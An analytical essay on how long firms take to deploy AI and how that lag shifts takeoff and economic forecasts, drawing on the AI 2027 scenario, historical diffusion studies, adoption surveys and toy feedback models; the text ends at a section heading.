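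The August forecasts also all assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. Someone using the August forecasts to predict when AI will change the insurance industry would have to account for both the chance of a political slowdown and the deployment lag.

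### How many months pass in AI 2027?

The scenario describes deployment through specific events. The table gives the time between them, counting "early" as February, "mid" as July and "late" as November.

| AI in the story | Later event | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| The first agents that can use a computer go on sale, mid-2025 | AI has started to take jobs, late 2026 | 16 |
| OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, late 2025 | It releases Agent-1 to the public, early 2026 | 3 |
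| Agent-1 is on sale, early 2026 | The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, late 2026 | 9 |
| Agent-3 can do the work of the best human coders, March 2027 | Agent-3-mini is on sale and firms have almost stopped hiring programmers, July 2027 | 4 |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 | Robots build more robots, 2028 | 1 to 12 |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 | AI controls practically everything, start of 2030 | 25 |

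Only the last row comes close to a full deployment lag. The intervals above it measure the start of deployment, because junior programmers can run into trouble long before most firms use AI for most of their coding.

Early in the AI 2027 scenario, adoption is delayed for familiar reasons. The first agents are unreliable, and the better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. The US Department of Defense wants OpenBrain's AI in late 2026 but integrates it slowly because of bureaucracy and its procurement process. By July 2027, consultants who help businesses install AI have better prospects than ever, which suggests that many businesses still haven't managed to install it.

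In 2027, much of the delay is OpenBrain's choice. In January, it decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the AI could be dangerous and partly to concentrate on research. The public gets nothing comparable until July, when competitors release AI that comes close to Agent-2. No adoption curve would capture these six months, because adoption can only start once a product is on sale.

AI 2027 leaves ordinary firms little time to catch up. If European insurers started adopting Agent-1 in early 2026 and took three to five years, as they expect to for AI agents, they would finish between early 2029 and early 2031, at least a year after superintelligence arrives in the scenario. The economic effects of Agent-1 would therefore come after several better generations of AI.

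Slow adoption would hardly affect the story's AI research, which takes place inside OpenBrain, but it could affect the company's finances. In 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing, so investors have to cover at least $5 billion. If slow adoption halved its sales, they would have to cover $22.5 billion. In the story, OpenBrain has no trouble raising money, and in July 2027 investors put billions into start-ups that build on its AI.

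### Can factories and power plants keep up?

The fastest changes come in the scenario's darker ending, in which OpenBrain continues the race with China. On AXRP, Lifland summarises it as an intelligence explosion in 2027 followed by an industrial explosion in 2028. AI designs robots, the robots build more robots, and special economic zones free the new industry from most regulations. Companies also convert existing factories rather than wait for new ones.

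Sceptics find this far too fast for physical industry. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the other participant draws a comparison with self-driving cars. Waymo's technology basically works, but replacing most taxis will still take years because factories and regulatory approval take time. The sceptic expects 10 to 20 years, compared with about two in the scenario, between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person can and 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

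The story puts AI's power demand in the United States at 33 gigawatts in 2026, or 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. Another common objection is that it doesn't explain how anyone would build the power plants and grid connections for what follows. The objection matters less for the intelligence explosion than for deployment. During 2027, OpenBrain's computing power grows only at its normal pace, and the extra progress comes from better algorithms. Running AI for the whole economy would take many more chips and more power.

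Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text to make it more engaging, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The scenario assumes that AI can progress without more chips, since smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips, and about half of AI's scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. Superintelligence therefore arrives before new chip factories do and can help build them. If AI progress had to wait for those factories, AI and the economy would improve each other slowly over decades.

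This is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow factories would delay superintelligence. It doesn't show how quickly the factories would follow.

The AI 2027 authors cite the Second World War, when American car plants were converted to make aircraft and tanks, as a precedent for converting industry quickly. They argue that superintelligent planners could organise a similar mobilisation faster. Lifland also stresses military competition. A country that kept AI out of its industry would expect a rival to use it and win, so both governments would have a strong reason to remove obstacles that would normally take years to clear.

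Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* allows a rough check. In the most comparable cases, including the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, sudden demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. The same speedup would double output every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for more mature types of robot.

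If production grew at these rates from December 2027, output of four-legged robots would be 9 to 32 times as high by the start of 2030, and output of the mature types would be 3 to 6 times as high. Even such fast growth would be far too little for robots to take over most physical work. New factories also take 6 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, so an American factory begun in December 2027 might not open before 2030.

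The wartime comparison therefore supports a rapid start in 2028 better than it supports AI control of practically everything by 2030. The 2030 outcome would require superintelligence to expand industry several times faster than any wartime government did. That may be possible, since no wartime government had superintelligent engineers or robots that could work around the clock. Epoch AI is unsure whether forecasts for robots based on the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

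### Ten years of waiting in AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a much longer timetable. It describes what Kokotajlo and his colleagues think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

These 120 months come before superintelligence exists, so they aren't a lag in deploying it, but they do give the economy time to adopt weaker AI. If firms needed five years to make wide use of the best AI available in 2030, they would finish in 2035, five years before superintelligence. In AI 2027, only nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence.

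Plan A is also meant to spread AI's benefits widely, and Kokotajlo thinks world output could double every year even during the slowdown. That 100% annual growth would be more than three times the usual threshold for transformative impact. The economy would therefore be transformed before superintelligence exists, whereas in AI 2027 the industrial explosion comes afterwards.

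## How long is the lag in practice, and does it shrink as AI improves?

In AI 2027, AI takes control of practically everything 25 months after superintelligence arrives, while Arnon's adoption curve for generative AI runs for 35 years. Part of the difference is that a superintelligence could do far more than a chatbot. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast organisations change, for which there are two centuries of data.

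### How long past technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a technology reached a country 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. In the version published in 2010, the average is 45 years.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simple form of the equation:

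log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(years since the invention − D)

Here t is the calendar year, a, b and c are constants, and D is the number of years the technology took to reach the country. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a country where growth in steamship use is slowing faster than in another must have started using them more recently. By this method, steam and motor ships reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so D is 25 years for the United States.

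The method gave usable results for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs that had enough data. For most of the others, it implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention.

The 47-year lag starts and ends at different points from the deployment lag in a takeoff model, so it would be a mistake to use one for the other. Comin and Hobijn count from a technology's invention, often long before it was worth buying, to its arrival in a country, often long before most people there use it. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Their results include examples of both problems. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years, counted from a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and for much of that time it was too expensive. 4G mobile networks have an average lag of two years, but the data count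 everyone who lives within range of a network, including people without a phone that can use it.

Newer technologies arrive faster. Comin and Hobijn found that the time a technology takes to reach a country falls by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and that this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. They add that the trend can't continue forever. Personal computers, which Fink and colleagues date to 1973, took 14 years to reach a country, so at this rate the lag would fall to zero for anything invented after about 2006.

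Fink and colleagues avoid negative waits by fitting a percentage decline, with the wait falling about 1.1% for each later year of invention. Extending their equation to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, gives a wait of about eight years. Their separate equation for inventions since 1990 gives a year and a half, but it is based on only three generations of mobile networks. They also state that the wait has fallen to 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the only technologies from after 2000 in their table are 3G and 4G, with waits of seven and two years.

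Even after a technology arrives, countries differ greatly in how much they use it. In 1994, Vietnam reached the level of computer use that the United States had in 1980, and developing economies on average use a technology about half as intensively as rich ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses a logistic curve, because Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't spread along such a curve when the measure includes how intensively each adopter uses them. The curve fits the number of people who have a computer better than it fits the amount of work they do on it, and output depends on the amount of work.

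### Why factories were slow to electrify

People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) reports that electricity supplied just over half of the power in American factories by 1919 and nearly 80% by 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

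David and Wright attribute most of the delay to existing factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Their owners had built them around steam or water power, with heavy shafts and belts that carried motion to the machines. Many owners just added electric motors to the old system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine got its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a firm could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

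The length of the deployment lag for factory electrification depends on when electricity became profitable. Counting from Edison's power station, factories took 37 years to get half of their power from electricity. But David and Wright write that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when electricity prices fell substantially. If the typical owner of a steam-powered factory couldn't have profited from switching before then, the deployment lag until factories got 80% of their power from electricity was only 12 to 15 years, and the rest of the famous forty-year delay came before switching was profitable.

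Other things besides the price of power also changed. Mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages relative to other prices rose to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. A modeller who treats the gains of the 1920s as typical of what follows a long lag would attribute some of the effects of expensive labour to electricity.

### Four years of AI, measured in different ways

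OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). This figure is not very useful for estimating a deployment lag, because it counts someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as someone who delegates half their job to AI.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

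Revenue gives another estimate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), a check of 18 months of forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At Davidson's value of $500 billion a year for each percentage point of the world's cognitive tasks, that would be 0.2% of those tasks if customers paid as much for AI as for the labour it replaced, or 2% if AI cost a tenth as much.

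The next table puts each of these shares on the same ten-year logistic curve (k = 0.44). It assumes that every share will eventually reach 100%. The last column counts from the start of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

| Measure | Share in 2026 | Year it reaches half | Years since the start of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | 2026 | 3 |
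| American businesses that use AI | 25% | 2029 | 6 |
| American employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | 2030 | 7 |
| World's cognitive tasks, if AI costs a tenth of the labour | 2% | 2035 | 12 |
| World's cognitive tasks, if AI costs as much as the labour | 0.2% | 2040 | 18 |

These dates are illustrative, since the real curves may be steeper or flatter and AI could not do most of the tasks in 2023. But the same technology on the same curve has a lag of three years or eighteen, depending only on what one counts. Two forecasters, one quoting "53% of employees" and the other "0.2% of tasks", could easily think they disagree about AI when they are measuring different things.

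The measures differ because each one requires more change than the one before. An employee can try a chatbot in a few minutes, often without asking permission. Daily use requires new habits and a job in which AI is useful every day. A firm has to reorganise before AI can do a large share of its work.

Counts of businesses are also a problem because most firms are small. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, stresses the fixed costs of AI. For example, a bank has to adapt a model to its private data before customers can use it as a customer service chatbot. If that costs $200,000 and each conversation saves $2, the chatbot pays for itself after 100,000 conversations. A large bank might have that many in a week, but a small one might never reach that number. The deployment lag hasn't begun at the small bank, even though the AI is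 cheaper per conversation than the staff.

### Users are up, profits are flat

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit. That share had not risen even as AI improved greatly.

Suppose a claims handler saves an hour a day with AI. The insurer's profit doesn't change unless it gives her more claims, employs fewer people or finds another worthwhile use for the hour. Even then, competition may force the insurer to pass the saving on to customers as lower premiums. AI would then have had its full economic effect, but the insurer could still truthfully report that profit hadn't changed. McKinsey's question also doesn't measure whether the effect has grown at companies that already answered yes, where it may have become ten times larger. I therefore read the flat 37% as fairly good evidence that few additional companies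 have started to benefit, but poor evidence about the total benefit.

Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than expected. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July. Revenue can rise while the share of companies with higher profits stays flat if existing customers are buying much more. A customer's spending on AI counts as revenue for OpenAI immediately, but it remains a cost to the customer until the reorganisation works.

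The surprising revenue doesn't necessarily mean that the deployment lag is getting shorter, because forecasters underestimated AI's abilities too. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. If AI improves sooner than expected and the lag stays the same, revenue also arrives sooner than expected. The AI Futures Project's forecasts from revenue depend on the same relationship.

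*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before, even though most doctors used AI for something.

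What happened next in the first of these examples fits the slogan less well. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically when a question seems to need one. Use of thinking models then rose dramatically, though users hadn't learned anything and no organisation had changed its procedures. The earlier delay was therefore partly due to a badly placed menu rather than slow human habits.

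### AI research inside an AI company

The most important lag for takeoff models is the one in AI research, which Davidson expected to be short. Anthropic has since published several figures on its own use of AI, each measuring something different.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. In October, Infobae reported from a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

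The figure for code is easier to check because a company can count contributions, but it measures less, since engineers still decide what to build and review the result, and a program 45 times as long isn't 45 times as useful. The 26% is closer to what a takeoff model needs, but it depends on an AI model's judgment of what counts as "leading" a piece of work, and that judgment may overstate AI's role.

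If both numbers are roughly right, coding went first and the rest of the research followed much more slowly. The AI Futures Project's model also puts coding before the rest of the research.

A logistic curve through Anthropic's two estimates has a k of at least 7. At that speed, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in about seven months, whereas Goldman Sachs estimated 8 to 12 years for the economy. This isn't a direct measurement of the lag, because a logistic curve can be fitted to any two such points and much of the rise must have come from better models. Still, if Anthropic's researchers had needed years to learn to delegate work to AI, the share couldn't have risen by 25 percentage points in six months, however good the models had become.

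If AI leading 26% of the work is comparable to AI performing 26% of the tasks, Anthropic passed Davidson's threshold of about 25% in the summer of 2026, and AI now adds more to the growth of the company's research than extra people and money do.

Few organisations are as well placed as Anthropic to use AI quickly. Its staff can use a model before anyone else, they know its weaknesses, and no regulator or customer has to approve how they write software. Anthropic's experience supports Davidson's assumption for AI laboratories, but it is hardly relevant to chip factories and even less relevant to hospitals.

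### The case that better AI needs less time

Davidson expects the deployment lag to be longer for weak AI than for strong AI. There are several reasons to agree, one of which is that AI that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than AI that can do only part of it.

AI can also do some of the work of adopting it. Much of that work is connecting software, cleaning up old records, writing instructions and testing the result. These are cognitive tasks, so AI that can do all cognitive tasks can do them, unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory.

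The third reason is competition. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan's arguments, suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI first and drive out slower rivals. The average lag would then fall even if no existing firm got faster. The incentive to adopt also grows as AI improves. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that leading lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, and the more of that hour AI can replace, the more a slow firm loses by waiting. Davidson expects competition to limit delays mainly in strategically important fields.

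Comin and Hobijn's model of past technologies contains a further argument for a shrinking lag. In the model, new versions of a technology appear all the time, and a version becomes cheaper to adopt as newer ones overtake it. Firms adopt it once the cost has fallen far enough. When the economy grows steadily, this gives:

D = constant × ln(1 + b) / γ

Here D is the wait in years, b stands for the barriers to adoption, and γ is the rate at which new versions improve. Doubling γ halves the wait, because firms wait for a version to fall a certain distance behind the newest one, and that happens sooner when new versions improve faster. For a technology that improves as quickly as AI, the wait would be very short.

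This result depends on the assumption that the cost of adopting a given version falls automatically as better ones appear. That seems reasonable for the price of software, but much less so for the cost of retraining nurses or getting a regulator's approval, which may stay the same whatever AI companies release next.

### The case that organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't expect the effects to be small.

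Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child is at risk of abuse. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Hardly any use complex machine learning, and none use transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots.

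They attribute this mainly to safety. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a strong sign of sepsis but doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed it yet. More complex models make such mistakes harder to find before anyone gets hurt, so better AI could take longer to deploy in these fields.

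Learning also takes time when it has to happen in the real world. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within hours, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because each improvement required more driving on real roads. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra says that developers have to wait for the failures AI could learn from, and that the public may not want to be guinea pigs while it learns.

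Finally, changing an organisation often requires agreement between many people, which a better model can't supply. The authors' guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. They also find that the parts of a workflow AI speeds up are rarely the ones that slow the whole workflow down, but this is a task bottleneck rather than a deployment lag.

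Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what should happen, since they want regulators to keep AI from spreading too fast in dangerous areas. If a government decides otherwise, the lag could shrink even if they are right about how organisations work.

### The lag as a function of capability

The two positions are easier to compare if the deployment lag is a sum of three parts:

lag = engineering + reorganisation + safety and law

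Davidson's arguments imply that strong AI reduces all three parts, at least where the delays come from the difficulty of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that it reduces the first part, but they expect the other two to stay about the same, and the third might grow in dangerous uses. The table applies these assumptions to four generations of AI. I made up the starting values of two, six and four years, and I assume that any part that shrinks is halved with each generation.

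| Generation of AI | All three parts shrink | Only engineering shrinks | Engineering shrinks, safety and law grow by a year each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Second | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 10.25 | 13.25 |

Suppose the fourth generation appears three years after the first. In the left-hand column, it would be in wide use seven and a half years before the first generation would have been. Firms would abandon their old projects and install the newest AI, and nearly all the economic effects would come at about the same time. In the middle column, the effects of the two generations arrive 15 months apart, and in the right-hand column, more than four years apart.

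In the same economy, a software company may resemble the first column, an insurer the second and a hospital the third. The average lag for the whole economy could therefore stay constant while lags shrank in some industries and grew in others.

### Which data would tell the two views apart?

The dispute is about whether firms adopt a single technology faster as it improves, and the historical studies can't settle it. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, but that compares different technologies, such as the telegraph and the mobile phone. Comin and Hobijn assume that the lag for each technology in each country is constant over time, because their data vary too little for them to estimate a change.

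Rapidly growing use of AI isn't enough either. Suppose the share of tasks that AI can do rises by 10 percentage points a year and firms are always five years behind. The share of tasks they use it for then also rises by 10 points a year, although the lag is constant. In general:

growth in use = earlier growth in capability × (1 + years by which the lag shrinks per year)

If the lag shrinks by half a year every year, use grows by 15 points a year in this example. Showing that the lag is shrinking therefore requires evidence that use is growing faster than capability grew when AI first became able to do the same tasks. Both must be measured on the same scale, preferably hours of work, because measures of use can differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

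The date when AI first became good enough is just as hard to establish. Tawil reports two tests from March 2026 with very different results. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of typical professional tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best AI system matched human quality in 4.17% of them. Judging by GDPval, firms already had a large amount of useful AI available to adopt in spring 2026, but judging by the Remote Labor Index, AI could do so little of the work that they had almost nothing to adopt.

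Reliability causes the same confusion. If AI is right 99% of the time but an employee has to check everything it does, the saving may be too small to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as one reason AI spreads slowly. But if the deployment lag starts only when AI is profitable, unreliability is a reason the lag hasn't started, and better AI would remove it. Some of the delay they expect could therefore disappear for the reason Davidson gives.

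A useful study would take one task, such as settling claims for spoiled food, and record when AI first saved money on it in a trial at a real workplace. It would then measure how long other firms took to give AI half of that work. Finally, it would repeat this for harder tasks that only later generations of AI could do. If Davidson is right, the lag gets shorter with each generation.

Comparing industries would show which part of the lag is shrinking. If the lag shrank for insurers' internal paperwork but not for medical diagnosis, safety and law would probably be the limit in medicine. Comparing new firms with established ones in the same industry would also help, because new firms have no old procedures to change. If new firms used far more AI, as new factories did with electric motors in the 1920s, reorganisation would be the main obstacle, and the lag would depend on how quickly these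 firms took over the market.

So far, the evidence for a short lag comes mostly from inside AI companies and from products that people can use on their own. McKinsey's flat 37% is what one would expect if ordinary firms were no faster with the AI of 2026 than with earlier AI, though a single survey question can't prove it. Even software developers can be slow to switch models. According to MIT FutureTech's summary, data from OpenRouter, where changing models is very easy, show that older models often keep their users after a better one appears.

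Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They don't expect self-improvement to remove the external limits, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it may become clear within a few years whether they're right about this.

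## How far do forecast dates move when the lag assumption changes?

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2035, and then decides that firms will need six years to adopt it instead of three. If AI progress doesn't depend on firms using AI, the capability milestone stays in 2035, and the date when firms use AI for all those tasks moves from 2038 to 2041. In general, without feedback from use to AI progress, a fixed lag of L years delays every date that depends on use by L years and doesn't change capability dates.

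In models where the use of AI feeds back into its development, a longer lag before use also delays better AI, so the forecast dates for both capability and economic use move later. The extra delay from this feedback depends mainly on how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

### A published model with a variable lag and no feedback

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) directly varies the lag, D, between frontier economies, such as the United States and China, and poorer countries. Frontier economies automate their work over 15 years along an S-shaped curve, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poorer countries get the same boost to growth D years later. D is 10 years in the central case, with 5 and 20 years as alternatives.

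In the model, adoption in poorer countries has no effect on AI, so raising D from 5 to 20 years delays their faster growth by exactly 15 years. The date when they reach a given income moves less. With the central settings, the model's equations imply that income per person in poorer countries reaches ten times its starting level after about 20 years with no lag and about 28.6 years with a ten-year lag. The delay is 8.6 years rather than ten because ordinary growth of 2.5% a year makes these countries about 28% richer during the lag.

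Latham-Proença reports income gaps and welfare losses instead of dates. Once both paths have received the full boost, the gap is:

income without the lag / income with the lag = exp(extra growth × D)

With 16 percentage points of extra growth, a ten-year lag leaves income at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, and a five-year lag leaves it at a little under half. A lag of a few years can therefore greatly reduce incomes in poorer countries, even in a model where the lag doesn't change the date AI arrives.

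A limit on how much AI ever automates can matter more than a lag. If automation stops at 75% of the tasks people do now, frontier growth peaks at 12.1%. If it stops at 50%, growth peaks at 7.7% and never reaches the 10% milestone, whatever the lag. At the central settings, growth never reaches 30%, the usual threshold for transformative impact, even with full automation.

Latham-Proença's accompanying post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, includes an objection along these lines from Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft. He points out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity, so they didn't just follow the frontier's adoption curve with a delay. Latham-Proença agrees that assuming the same path is probably too optimistic. A country that follows the same path later still reaches a milestone such as "AI does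 90% of the work", but a country whose adoption stops short of that level never does.

The model also shows why it can be a mistake to change the lag and nothing else. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, and machines are less competitive in poorer countries, where wages are low and capital is expensive. The lag is the time that falling machine costs need to make up for this disadvantage:

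D = years for machine costs to halve × log2(cost disadvantage)

If costs halve every three years and the cost disadvantage is tenfold, the lag D is about ten years. If costs fall faster, D and the frontier's own transition shorten in the same proportion. A forecaster who cuts the transition from 15 years to 5 because costs halve every year, but leaves D at ten years, is therefore implicitly assuming that the cost disadvantage has grown from about tenfold to about a thousandfold.

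The 15-year transition includes another lag, which D does not capture. Latham-Proença allows a few years for AI research and software, then roughly another decade for factories, power, regulation and reorganisation within frontier economies. If those steps stretched the transition to 30 years, frontier growth would pass 10% in about year 18 instead of year 9.

Some forecasts give an amount for a fixed year, so a longer lag lowers the amount. In Arnon's projection, AI makes the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. If adoption ran three years late, the gain would be about 0.9% in 2035 and would reach 1.5% in 2038. Arnon also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. If the savings follow output, a three-year delay would probably cut that reduction by more than half, because most of the extra output comes near the end of that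 period.

### A worked example with feedback

The next example is an illustration, not a forecast. It adds a lag to a toy model that Davidson describes in a note in Open Philanthropy's copy of his report. Let x be the share of tasks AI can do, t the time in years and L the deployment lag:

dx/dt = (1/12) / (1 − x(t − L))

At the start, AI can do none of the tasks. Without its help, researchers would add one-twelfth of all tasks to what AI can do each year and finish after 12 years. With its help, the yearly gain is one-twelfth divided by the share of tasks people still do, which depends on what AI could do L years earlier, where L is the lag. Once AI does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and progress is twice as fast.

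With no lag, the solution is x − x²/2 = t/12, so x reaches 100% after six years. With a lag of six years, nobody has any AI to use for the first six years, and x climbs steadily to 50%. After that:

x = 0.5 − ln(1 − (t − 6)/12)

This reaches 100% after 10.7 years. Shorter lags require repeating the same calculation for each period of L years, using the previous period's result.

The table gives years from the start. In the last two columns, the lag does not apply to AI research, which is the only source of feedback.

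| Lag | Full capability | Full use | Full capability, research exempt | Full use, research exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | 7.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 years | 9.3 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 years | 10.7 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| AI never deployed | 12.0 | Never | 6.0 | Never |

The first year of lag delays full capability by 1.6 years. Each of the next two years of lag adds about 0.8 years, and each of the three after that adds about half a year. However long the lag, full capability takes at most 12 years, because that is how long people would need to reach it without AI.

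The first year of lag delays the forecast date so much because, without a lag, most of the speedup comes at the end. AI masters the first half of the tasks in four and a half years, the second half in a year and a half, and the last fifth in less than three months. Progress this fast is possible only if researchers use every improvement immediately.

With a one-year lag, AI can do 84% of tasks after seven years, but the AI in use can do only 64%. Progress is then 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 6.1 times if researchers could use the newest AI. The loss compounds, because slower progress this year leaves researchers with weaker AI next year. Lengthening an already long lag removes less speedup, because there is much less left to lose.

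If AI research is exempt from the lag, the lag affects only the dates of use, as in a model without feedback. With a six-year lag, full use then comes after 12 years instead of 16.7. Ordinary firms take six years to adopt AI in both cases, so slow adoption in AI development accounts for the whole 4.7-year difference.

Real AI development is somewhere between these cases. AI companies seem to adopt their own models within months, but they also need chips, and chipmakers may be slower. In a 2026 paper quoted in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek calculate that full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, by which they mean growth that keeps accelerating without limit. If they are right, most of the economy could lag far behind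 in adopting AI without slowing its development much, as long as software research did not lag.

### Weaker feedback makes a lag less costly

The example assumes very strong feedback, since AI that does 99% of the tasks makes progress a hundred times as fast. Raising the denominator to a power a between 0 and 1 weakens it:

dx/dt = (1/12) / (1 − x(t − L))^a

Full capability takes 12 / (1 + a) years if there is no lag and 12 years if nobody ever uses AI. The difference is the longest delay that any lag could cause.

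| Strength of feedback, a | Full capability with no lag | Longest possible delay from a lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 8.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.21 | 9.9 years | 2.1 years |

The value in the last row comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 simplification of the AI Futures Project's model. It has eight parameters, and none of them is a deployment lag, so AI takes over a research task as soon as it is able to. The amount of research done is:

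research = (human labour / share of tasks left to people)^α × (computing power)^ζ

At the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21, so automating 99% of the tasks multiplies research by about 2.6, not by 100. Experiments need computing power as well as labour, and in this model computing power grows on a schedule that doesn't depend on AI's help. Most of the growth in research comes from this scheduled growth in computing power.

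Two years is only a rough estimate of a lag's possible effect in METR's model, because that model also makes software harder to improve as it gets better. But the comparison shows that the effect of a lag depends heavily on the feedback. Slow adoption in AI laboratories should matter less to a forecaster who believes that computing power limits research than to one who believes that a shortage of researchers does.

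The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models. The group attributes a significant part of the change to expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Slow adoption inside an AI company would also push the forecast later, but the three to five years don't measure that effect because the group made other changes too.

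Assumptions unrelated to deployment can move the date much further. METR reports that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the one before. If a forecaster is unsure about it, knowing whether engineers adopt a new model in one month or six does little to narrow the forecast.

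### Davidson's model with and without automation

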